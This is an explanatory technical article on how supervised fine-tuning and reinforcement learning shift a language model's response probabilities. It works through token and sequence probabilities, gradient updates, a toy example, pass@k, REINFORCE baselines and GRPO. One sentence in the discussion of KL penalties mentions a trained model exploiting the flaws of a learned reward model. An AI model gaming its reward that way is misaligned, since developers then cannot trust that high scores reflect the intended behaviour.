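# How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the probability of a language model's responses

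## What is the probability of a sequence, and how does training change it?

Developers mainly use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) to change a language model's behaviour after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Most chat assistants, and most models that work through mathematics or write code, go through both, usually SFT first. In SFT, the developer supplies example responses and trains the model to imitate them. In RL, the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods change the probability that the model gives to each possible response. Many claims about how they differ, such as that SFT memorises while RL generalises, or that RL only sharpens what a model can already do, are claims about which responses become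 more or less likely.

### From tokens to whole responses

A language model handles text as a string of tokens. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word or a single character; *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand", which a model may treat as three separate tokens. At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

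pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. The probabilities are all above zero and add up to 1, so raising one option's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

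π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. This follows exactly from the chain rule of probability. The same calculation works for text the model didn't write. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains that anyone who runs a model locally can force it to take a chosen token at each position and record the probability it gave to that token. SFT depends on this because its training texts often come from sources other than the model.

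A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks very fast as the response gets longer. If each token in a 500-token response, about a page of English, has probability 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²³. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 0.0066, or roughly 1 in 150. Raising each token's probability by 10% therefore multiplies the response's probability by about 5 × 10²⁰. A probability as small as 10⁻²³ doesn't mean the text is unusual. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of that length, and a uniform distribution would give each a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰.

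Logarithms make such numbers manageable because they turn the product into a sum. A response's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, with the sign reversed. With natural logarithms, the NLL is 52.7 for the response at 0.9 per token and 5.0 for the one at 0.99.

In real responses, uncertainty varies widely from token to token. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They measured the entropy of the model's distribution at more than a million token positions. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. About half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The uncertain positions tended to hold words like "however", "suppose" and "since", where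 the reasoning can branch. The near-certain ones mostly completed a word, a formula or a piece of code.

A more realistic 500-token response might have 400 tokens with probability 0.999 and 100 with probability 0.6. Its probability is about 4 × 10⁻²³, close to that of a response whose tokens all have probability 0.9. The probabilities of the 400 easy tokens multiply to 0.67, so nearly all of the improbability comes from the 100 branch points.

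### Probable responses and correct ones

Pretraining fits a model to the frequencies of text, so high probability means "typical, not correct", in the words of *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested how well probability predicts correctness in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. For each of the 164 programming problems in a set called HumanEval, they drew many programs from the model, selected one by its probability and ran it against unit tests. Selecting the program with the highest average log-probability per token worked better than choosing at random, so the model's probabilities carried some information about correctness. Selecting by the summed log-probability, which is the log-probability of the whole sequence, could do slightly worse than random,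 probably because each extra token lowers the sum and so favors short programs.

A toy case keeps the two things apart. Suppose that a model can give just three responses to some mathematics problem:

| Response | Model's probability | Logit (C as zero) | Reward | Demonstrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a common wrong answer | 0.70 | 4.25 | 0 | no |
| B: a correct answer by a familiar route | 0.29 | 3.37 | 1 | no |
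| C: a correct answer by an unusual route | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The reward is a score for the response, here 1 if correct and 0 if not. "Demonstrated" means a developer has supplied C as an example to imitate. The argmax is the option with the highest value in a given column. A has the highest model probability, while B and C tie for the highest reward.

Treating whole responses as the options of one softmax is a simplification, because a real model doesn't have a separate logit for each response. If B and C open with the same sentence, the factors for that sentence appear in both products, so training that makes the sentence more likely raises the probability of both. Different prompts also share parameters, so training on one problem changes the probabilities of answers to others.

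*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, describes this spillover with a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2024). For a small step, the change in the log-probabilities at another prompt is the learning rate times a product of three terms. The first is the model's error on the training example, the second measures how strongly the two prompts depend on the same parameters, and the third converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. Whole responses are harder to analyze because the effective input at each position includes all the earlier tokens, so the paper analyzes only the first token. Even then, the second term involves matrices with as many columns as the model has parameters, which makes direct calculation infeasible for a model with 7 billion parameters. The three-response case shows only the arithmetic within one prompt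 and leaves out these effects on other prompts.

### What each method trains on

SFT needs prompts paired with responses, called demonstrations, which may be written by people or by another model. The post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the number of examples as about 10,000 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, and about a million, mostly synthetic, for the open model Tülu 3. Training lowers the average NLL of the demonstrations. This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. The training signal is dense because every token of a demonstration is a target. But nobody grades the responses during training, so the model learns from mistaken demonstrations just as it does from correct ones. In the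 toy case, the data consist of C alone, with an NLL of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A and B do not occur in the data, so the loss does not reflect that one of them is right.

RL needs prompts and a way of scoring, but no ready-made responses. The model samples responses, and a reward function gives each one a number. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a common setup for reasoning tasks, in which the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and RL starts from the model produced by SFT. For qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, developers often use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. RL aims to maximise the average reward over the model's own responses. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the two objectives side by side. SFT averages over a fixed dataset, while RL averages over whatever the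 model currently produces. In the toy case, the average reward is 0.70 × 0 + 0.29 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.30. The policy gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises this average, and training estimates it from the sampled responses.

The signal in RL is sparse because a whole response usually gets only one number, however long it is. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company that sells access to training tools, compares this to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns who won but not which move decided the game. Imitating a stronger model is more like watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions a novice seldom reaches.

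### The vocabulary of the comparison

RL researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy in the toy case is the column 0.70, 0.29, 0.01.

Training is on-policy when its responses come from the current model and off-policy when they come from another source. For example, ten fresh samples from the toy model, about seven of them A, are on-policy data, and a copy of C from a textbook is off-policy data. Lambert notes that the term is used more loosely in preference tuning, where responses also count as on-policy if they come from an earlier version of the same model. SFT is usually off-policy, but it can be on-policy if a developer samples the model's own responses, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on those.

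The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It depends on their order because it averages over samples from the first distribution, P. The forward KL puts the target first, and the reverse KL puts the model first. Suppose the target gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, while the model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. The forward KL is larger because half of the target's samples are the response that the model almost never gives, and each of these adds a large amount to the average. The reverse KL averages over the model's samples, which rarely include that response.

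In RL, developers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the new model's KL divergence from it. If the toy model moved all its probability to B, for example, its KL divergence from the reference would be −ln 0.29, or 1.24. Lambert's *Lecture 3* calls the penalty critical when the reward comes from a learned reward model, because the new model can exploit the reward model's flaws. When a program checks the answer instead, developers often weaken or drop the penalty.

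Finally, the pass rate is the probability that one sample is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is. For a single problem with pass rate p, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The toy model's pass rate is 0.30, so its pass@10 is about 0.97, although its most probable answer is wrong. The gap between pass rate and pass@k can be as wide in practice. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which the largest Codex model had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, a hundred samples give about a 39% chance of solving the problem with the 0.005 pass rate. Codex solved 28.8% of all the HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

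The formula for pass@k gives biased results when p is estimated from a limited number of samples. To avoid this bias, Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated the chance that k programs picked at random from the 200 would include at least one correct program. This has become the standard estimator.

### A question about credit

In 2025, a commenter on an online forum questioned whether SFT and RL are as different as this description makes them look. The commenter had read a paper in which models did badly at something after SFT but not after RL, and the only explanation the commenter could see was the source of the training text. The commenter asked whether an RL update that gives every token in a response equal credit for the reward is just SFT on the sampled text, weighted by the reward.

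Much current RL training does give every token in a response the same credit. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) point out that GRPO and DAPO, two popular RL algorithms for reasoning, give a filler phrase such as "Let me think" the same credit as the calculation that determines the answer. Other methods treat tokens unequally. Khandoga and colleagues hide parts of the reasoning and give more weight to the tokens whose removal most reduces the probability of the answer. This beat uniform credit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues update only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, which matched full training on an 8-billion-parameter model and improved on it at 14 and 32 billion. *RL in Name Only?* argues that the standard set-up, with uniform credit, is effectively equivalent to outcome-driven supervised learning. For a single sampled response, the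 plain policy gradient is the SFT gradient times a weight, but the two methods still differ in where the response comes from and what values the weight can take.

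## What does one step of supervised fine-tuning do?

SFT works by gradient descent. For each batch of demonstrations, the training program calculates how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, or step size, sets how far the parameters move. The effect on probabilities is easiest to follow at the logits, where the derivative of the loss has a simple form.

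### The push on each token

The loss is the demonstration's NLL, with one term for each token:

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Let c be the demonstrated token at some position. The softmax formula gives

log p_c = z_c − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of this with respect to z_c is 1 − p_c, and with respect to any other logit zᵢ it is −pᵢ. Lowering the NLL means raising log p_c, so a step of size η changes the logits by

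Δz_c = η(1 − p_c) and Δzᵢ = −η pᵢ for every other token i.

The upward push on the demonstrated token equals the sum of the downward pushes on all the others. The others share it in proportion to their probabilities, so the model's favorite alternative takes the largest part. (These formulas treat the logits as free to move. In a real model the parameters move and the logits follow.)

The push on the demonstrated token's logit is largest when the model gave that token a low probability. With η = 1, the push is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5, and 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. It can never exceed 1, so a token with a probability of one in a million gets almost the same push as a token with a probability of one in a hundred. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) pointed out this bound for image classifiers trained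 with the same loss.

SFT pushes harder on average when the model gives the demonstrations lower probability. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average probability that models gave to the tokens in their SFT data before training. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, about 0.5 on medical reasoning, and about 0.01 on puzzles with words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The push on each token is 1 − p, so it averages about 0.2 in mathematics and about 0.99 in the puzzles.

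The push is just as uneven within one demonstration. In the 500-token response described earlier, the 400 easy tokens, each with probability 0.999, get a total push of 0.4, while the 100 branch points, each with probability 0.6, get a total of 40. About 99% of the push therefore falls on a fifth of the tokens. Some unlikely tokens are important to the reasoning and others are quirks or mistakes of whoever wrote the demonstration, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them. A later section discusses whether a different loss should.

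### Training on C

In the toy case, one step of size 1 on C changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.70, −0.29 and +0.99. The table shows the probabilities after this step and after further steps on the same demonstration.

| Steps taken | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct, demonstrated) | Next push on C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.367 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
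| 2 | 0.467 | 0.364 | 0.169 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.271 | 0.416 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.120 | 0.749 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.910 | 0.09 |

The first step multiplies C's probability by about 4.5. It also raises B's probability from 0.290 to 0.367, even though B is not the demonstrated response and its logit falls. This happens because probabilities depend on differences between logits, and A's logit falls much further. The step multiplies the exponential of A's logit by 0.50, the exponential of B's logit by 0.75, and the sum of all three exponentials by 0.59. B's probability is its share of that sum, so it rises. From the second step on, C's share of the sum is so large that B's probability falls too.

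The pass rate rises from 0.30 to 0.41 in that first step only because the demonstrated response was correct and the model's most probable response was wrong. If the developer had demonstrated A by mistake, the same formula would have given probabilities of 0.806, 0.185 and 0.008, and the pass rate would have fallen to 0.19.

A step of size 1 on the logits is much bigger than a typical step, but small gains per token multiply over a real response. If C were 100 tokens long, its probability of 0.01 would correspond to a geometric mean of 0.955 per token. Raising that mean to 0.970 would produce the full 4.5-fold increase.

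### Where the loss is lowest

Suppose that ten people each write a solution to the toy problem. Six write B, three write C and one writes A by mistake. The average push on each logit is now the response's share of the demonstrations minus the model's probability, which gives −0.60 for A, +0.31 for B and +0.29 for C. All three pushes are zero, and the loss is lowest, when the model's probabilities match the shares: 0.1 for the mistaken answer A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. The average NLL is still 0.90 at that point, because no model can predict which of the ten people wrote the next solution.

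The same holds for any set of demonstrations. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* derives this by splitting the average NLL into the entropy of the demonstrations, which training can't change, and the KL divergence from the demonstrations' distribution to the model's. SFT therefore minimises this divergence, called the forward KL.

Most SFT datasets have only one response per prompt, so that response's demonstrated share is 1, and the loss is lowest when the model gives it probability 1. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* explains that a softmax with finite logits can't reach probability 1 and only approaches it as the correct option's logit grows far beyond all the others. The pushes shrink as the probability rises. In the toy case, C takes about 70 steps to reach 0.99 and about 670 to reach 0.999.

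*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same endpoint as a limit. It starts from the original model's distribution and adds a constant β to the demonstrated token's logit, which leaves the relative odds of all the other tokens unchanged. In the toy case, adding 4.6 to C's logit gives a target of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50. As β grows without bound, the target approaches probability 1 on the demonstrated token, which is the target of ordinary SFT. A finite β would give training a stopping point that ordinary SFT lacks. Zhao and colleagues argue that, without one, ordinary SFT removes the variety that a later RL stage needs.

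That argument is about the target, and a short run may end far from it. Because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, one that sees a single solution to each of many similar problems can also learn the range of ways people solve them. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, demonstrates something like this in a small classifier. Ren trained a four-layer network on 5,000 synthetic points with known class probabilities, but gave it only one label per point. When early stopping would have ended training, most of the network's predictions were near the true probabilities. By the time training converged, the network had nearly memorised the labels and gave them probabilities close to 1. So the amount of training matters a great deal, at least in a system that small.

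### Teacher forcing and the missing paraphrase

During SFT, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It is efficient because a mask hides later tokens, which lets the training program score every position of a demonstration in one pass. In ordinary use, the model instead continues from tokens it generated itself, including its mistakes.

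With teacher forcing, the loss is a sum of separate terms, each comparing one demonstrated token with the model's distribution at that position. Suppose a demonstration continues with "Therefore", to which the model assigns a probability of 0.05. It assigns 0.60 to "So", which would be an equally good continuation, and 0.00001 to an irrelevant noun. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the logit of "Therefore" by 0.95 and lowers those of "So" and the noun by 0.60 and 0.00001. The logit of "So" falls 60,000 times as much as the noun's because the step lowers each alternative in proportion to its probability, regardless of how well it fits.

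The loss depends only on the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens. It does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability between good paraphrases and errors. Suppose two versions of the toy model both give the demonstration, C, a probability of 0.01. The first gives the remaining 0.99 to A, which is incorrect, and the second gives it to B, which is correct. Both versions have the same NLL on the demonstration, but the first has a pass rate of 0.01 and the second has a pass rate of 1.

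If a response matches the demonstration for only its first 20 tokens, the step pushes up the probabilities of those tokens and pushes down the logit of the response's 21st token. The later tokens follow a prefix that doesn't occur in the demonstration, so the loss has no term for them. Their probabilities can change only indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for both texts.

### Similar responses rise too

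These indirect changes are large enough to measure. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) used the formula from the previous section to predict which responses would become more or less likely. They tested the predictions on models from two open families, Pythia (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (0.5 and 1.8 billion).

Ren and Sutherland took 5,000 training examples from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, which pair each prompt with a preferred and a less preferred response. SFT used only the preferred responses. They then picked 500 of the training prompts and assembled a range of other types of response to each. Every 25 updates, they recorded the model's average log-probability for each type.

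The demonstrations themselves rose throughout, from an average log-probability of about −130 to about −90. That is a factor of e⁴⁰, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁷, in the probability of a typical demonstration. The other responses followed three patterns:

- Rephrasings of the demonstration by ChatGPT, the less preferred response to the same prompt, preferred responses from the test set and even unrelated English sentences all rose slightly at first and then declined.
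- Random strings of words, and the demonstration's own words in scrambled order, declined from the start.
- Demonstrations that belonged to other training prompts kept rising when paired with the wrong prompt, though more slowly than the correct pairs.

Ren and Sutherland explain these patterns by two opposing effects of training on a demonstration. The first raises the probability of responses that depend on the parameters in a similar way. The second lowers the probability of every response other than the demonstration, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Fluent English is similar enough to the demonstration that it becomes more likely at first, while the first effect barely raises the probability of scrambled text. As the model becomes confident in the demonstration, the first effect weakens and the second outweighs it. Mismatched demonstrations keep becoming more likely because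 the model also trains on them under their own prompts.

The explanation predicts the order of events well. Ren also found that preferred responses from the test set tended to start declining later than generic English sentences, which resemble the demonstrations less. It is less clear why the balance between the two forces shifts when it does. Both forces come from the same error, the gap between the model's distribution and the demonstrated token, so both weaken as the gap closes. In the toy case, which has no shared parameters, B also rises and then falls, only because C takes up more of the total.

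Two responses are similar in this sense if training on them would change the model's parameters in similar ways, even if their meanings differ. Ren and Sutherland found that, for the models they studied, all the responses written by ChatGPT were very similar to one another, however different their content. A developer who fine-tunes on one model's output may therefore make that model's style more likely across a wide range of answers.

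The mismatched demonstrations might help explain why SFT can increase hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. If training makes the answer to question B more likely as a response to question A, the model may start to use phrases from B's answer when it answers A. Ren's example is code that calls "fscore", a function that doesn't exist in the popular Python library being used, but whose name may well appear in forum posts about the same topic. Ren presents this as a hypothesis. The experiments tracked probabilities, and a mismatched answer can become many times more likely and still be far too rare to appear in a sample.

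### Long training and overconfidence

Because the push fades but never stops, each further pass over the training data, called an epoch, raises the model's confidence in its training answers. On new problems, the model is often just as confident in wrong answers. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects repeated sampling. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model that had only been pretrained, on 12,000 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. The demonstrations contained only the final answers.

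| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model became steadily more likely to solve a problem with one sample (pass@1) and steadily less likely to solve it with 256 (pass@256). This can happen only when pass@k is averaged over several problems, because on a single problem it always rises with the pass rate. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each with probability 0.1 per sample. The first model has a pass@1 of 50%, and more samples don't help it. The second model has a pass@1 of only 10%, but it overtakes the first model at seven samples and reaches 81% at sixteen.

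Training made Llama-3-8B more like the first kind of model. The team measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the answer produced by choosing the most probable token at every position. This probability rose over the four epochs, but by the end only a small portion of the highly confident answers were correct. When a model gives nearly all its probability to a wrong answer, extra samples mostly repeat that answer. Pass@k also declined in the 70-billion-parameter version.

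Easy problems contributed most to the damage. The team computed how a step on unseen training problems of each difficulty level would affect pass@256 on the test set. Early in the first epoch, a step on problems of any level would have raised it. Near the end of that epoch, a step on the second-easiest level would no longer have raised it, and a step on the easiest level would have lowered it.

The effect was much weaker when the demonstrations included worked reasoning, as they commonly do for current reasoning models. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.0% after three and 9.9% after five. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7%, then fell to 60.9%, a drop about the size of the measurement error. The model's confidence in its most likely final answer also grew much less, plausibly because many different chains of reasoning lead to the same final answer. Training can therefore make each demonstrated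 text more probable without concentrating probability on one answer to a new problem.

There is also some evidence that confidence causes the drop in pass@k. When Chen, Raventós and colleagues changed the training loss so that the push faded much earlier, the model trained on worked reasoning was less confident after five epochs. Its pass@64 was 64.3%, compared with 60.9% under the original loss, but its pass@1 was lower, at 7.8% compared with 9.9%.

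## What does one step of reinforcement learning do?

In RL, the training program uses the scores of the model's own responses to change the model's parameters. The standard method comes from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams called this family of algorithms REINFORCE. He worked with small networks of randomly firing units, but the derivation requires only that the model's output probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, so it also applies to language models.

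### From scores to a gradient

For one prompt x, the average reward is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The rewards are fixed numbers, so a change of parameters affects J only through the probabilities:

∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y | x)

Here ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the parameters. No program can add up a term for every possible response. It can't yet estimate the sum by sampling either because, as Lambert points out, ∇π is not a probability distribution. The log-derivative identity gets around this. The derivative of log π is ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇ log π, and substituting this gives

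∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

This is an average over the model's own responses, so sampling can estimate it. The program draws some responses, computes the gradient that would make each one more likely, multiplies that gradient by the response's reward, and averages the results. The factor π doesn't appear in the code because sampling already draws likely responses more often. The method doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a unit test or a person's judgment. Williams proved that, with one learning rate for all parameters, the average update points exactly along the gradient of the expected reward, though a single update can point in a very different direction.

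### Probability times advantage

The previous section gave the derivatives of a response's log-probability: 1 − p with respect to its own logit, and −pᵢ with respect to any other logit. Putting these into the policy gradient gives the expected change in the logit of response i for a step of size η:

Δzᵢ = η Σ_y p_y R_y (1[y = i] − pᵢ) = η pᵢ (Rᵢ − J)

The symbol 1[y = i] equals 1 when the sampled response is i and 0 otherwise. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) gives the same algebra line by line for general softmax policies. Rᵢ − J is response i's advantage, so the expected change in a response's logit is its probability times its advantage.

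In the toy case the average reward is 0.30, and a step of size 1 has these effects:

| Response | Probability before | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.700 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.210 | 0.608 |
| B (correct) | 0.290 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.203 | 0.381 |
| C (correct) | 0.010 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.007 | 0.011 |

The RL step raises the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.39, close to the 0.41 that one SFT step on C produced. But it multiplies C's probability by only 1.08, while the SFT step multiplied it by 4.5. C's 8% increase is mostly a by-product of A's decline, as B's gain was in the SFT step. The increase in C's own logit accounts for only 0.7%.

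B and C are equally correct, but B's logit rises 29 times as much because the model produces B 29 times as often. An average step therefore does little to raise the logit of a good response that the model rarely produces.

### What one batch does

A real training program never computes this average exactly. It draws a handful of responses and uses those. For a single draw of response c with advantage A, Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the changes as

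Δz_c = η(1 − p_c)A and Δzᵢ = −η pᵢ A for every other response i.

With a step of size 1, and with 0.30 subtracted from each reward, the three possible draws in the toy case give:

| Response drawn | Chance | Advantage | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit | Change in C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.090 | +0.087 | +0.003 |
| B | 0.29 | +0.70 | −0.490 | +0.497 | −0.007 |
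| C | 0.01 | +0.70 | −0.490 | −0.203 | +0.693 |

Weighting the rows by their chances and adding them up gives −0.21, +0.203 and +0.007 again.

The bottom row is the SFT step on C (−0.70, −0.29 and +0.99) multiplied by 0.7, so it has the same direction. It lowers the logit of B even though B is a correct response, because a draw of C gives no information about B's reward.

Li concludes that rarely chosen options get larger updates, which lets a model learn quickly from surprises. This applies only once the rare option has been sampled. By Li's formula for the overall size of an update, sampling C moves the logits seven times as far as sampling A. But a group of eight samples includes C with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. In the other groups, C's logit moves by 0.007 at most. When C appears once in a group, averaging over the eight samples reduces the push on C's logit to about 0.09.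 C's logit therefore barely changes for most of training and occasionally rises sharply, whereas SFT on C raises it at every step.

### What the size of a reward changes

One step of RL can change the probabilities of two responses by very different amounts even if they have the same reward. In the toy case, B and C have the same reward, but B gains 0.091 in probability and C gains 0.0008. A changes the most, losing 0.092, even though its reward is 0.

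A response's reward alone doesn't determine the direction or size of the push on its logit. If C scored 0.2 instead of 1, the average reward would be 0.292, C's advantage would be negative, and training would push its logit down despite the positive reward. If B scored 2 and C still scored 1, the average would be 0.59, and the push on C's logit would fall from 0.007 to about 0.004. If two responses are equally probable, the one with the higher reward gets the larger push, but each push still depends on how far the reward is from the average.

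The average enters the logit formula by itself, through the algebra, but training programs also subtract it explicitly from each reward. Lambert gives the standard proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Subtracting a number b from every reward adds the following term to the gradient:

−b Σ_y π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = −b Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = −b ∇(1) = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the derivative of their sum is zero. The proof works for any baseline b, meaning any number that doesn't depend on the sampled response.

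A baseline reduces noise, sometimes by a large factor. Suppose the developer adds 10 to every reward in the toy case, so that A scores 10 while B and C score 11. Without a baseline, a draw of A raises A's logit by 3.0, although A is wrong, and a draw of B or C lowers it by 7.7. The average change is still −0.21, but the standard deviation of the change from a single draw is 4.9. If the program subtracts the new average reward of 10.3, the added 10 cancels out, the advantages return to −0.30 and +0.70, and the standard deviation falls to 0.18. Without the baseline, the program would need about 700 times as many samples to estimate the gradient equally well.

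Noise of this kind can also change where training ends. Williams describes a unit with two possible outputs and rewards that are always positive. Without a baseline, each update makes whichever output the unit produced more likely, so training resembles a biased random walk and can settle on the worse output. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update favors the better output. The average reward is a convenient baseline, but it doesn't quite minimise the variance of the updates. The baseline that does is harder to estimate, and Williams cites simulations by Peter Dayan in which it sped up learning only slightly.

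Doubling all the rewards doubles every advantage, and therefore the gradient. In plain gradient ascent, this has the same effect as doubling the step size. But most programs use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which largely cancels a uniform doubling. If the developer also uses a KL penalty and doesn't change its coefficient, doubling the rewards halves the penalty's weight relative to the rewards.

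### GRPO and the standard deviation

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for RL on language models, usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward. That network is expensive when the model is large. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, uses the group's average reward as the baseline, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

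Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

In a group with six copies of A and two of B, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each B gets an advantage of +1.73 and each A gets −0.58. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the reward's scale. Scoring correct answers as 100 instead of 1 would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the rewards.

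The group's average includes the response under evaluation, which violates the condition that a baseline must not depend on that response. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless, because the resulting advantage equals the advantage measured against the average of the other responses, multiplied by (G − 1)/G for a group of size G. With eight responses, the step is an eighth smaller.

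The division by the standard deviation has a more lasting effect, because it changes how much weight each prompt gets. For right-or-wrong rewards with k correct responses out of G, Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update is exactly

g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and incorrect responses, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division, the factor in front is σ². For a group of eight:

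| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Prompt's weight without division (σ²) | Prompt's weight with division (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.109 | 0.331 |

(If all eight rewards are equal, σ is zero and the prompt contributes nothing, a problem for a later section.)

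*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard prompts get more weight than they would under the plain policy gradient, and proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division. Evenly split prompts still get the most weight. When one response in a group of eight gets a different reward from the other seven, the division raises the prompt's weight from 44% to 66% of an evenly split prompt's weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes GRPO as giving the most emphasis to prompts where nearly all responses get the same reward, but this is true only of the one response that differs, not of the prompt as a whole. The difference between hard and easy prompts may also be small in practice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured GRPO runs with groups of eight and found that, among groups with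 mixed rewards, the factor 1/σ averaged 2.84 for the harder prompts and 2.43 for the easy ones, a difference of about 17%.

The division can also be seen as a change of objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that the plain policy gradient performs gradient ascent on the pass rate p averaged over prompts, while GRPO with large groups does so on the average of roughly 2 arcsin √p. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so the same gain in pass rate counts for more at those extremes. For a single prompt, the two objectives rise and fall together and are highest when every response is correct. They differ in how they distribute limited training among many prompts. In the toy case, GRPO with a very large group would multiply all three logit changes by 1/√0.21, or 2.18, so B's logit would still rise 29 times as much as C's.

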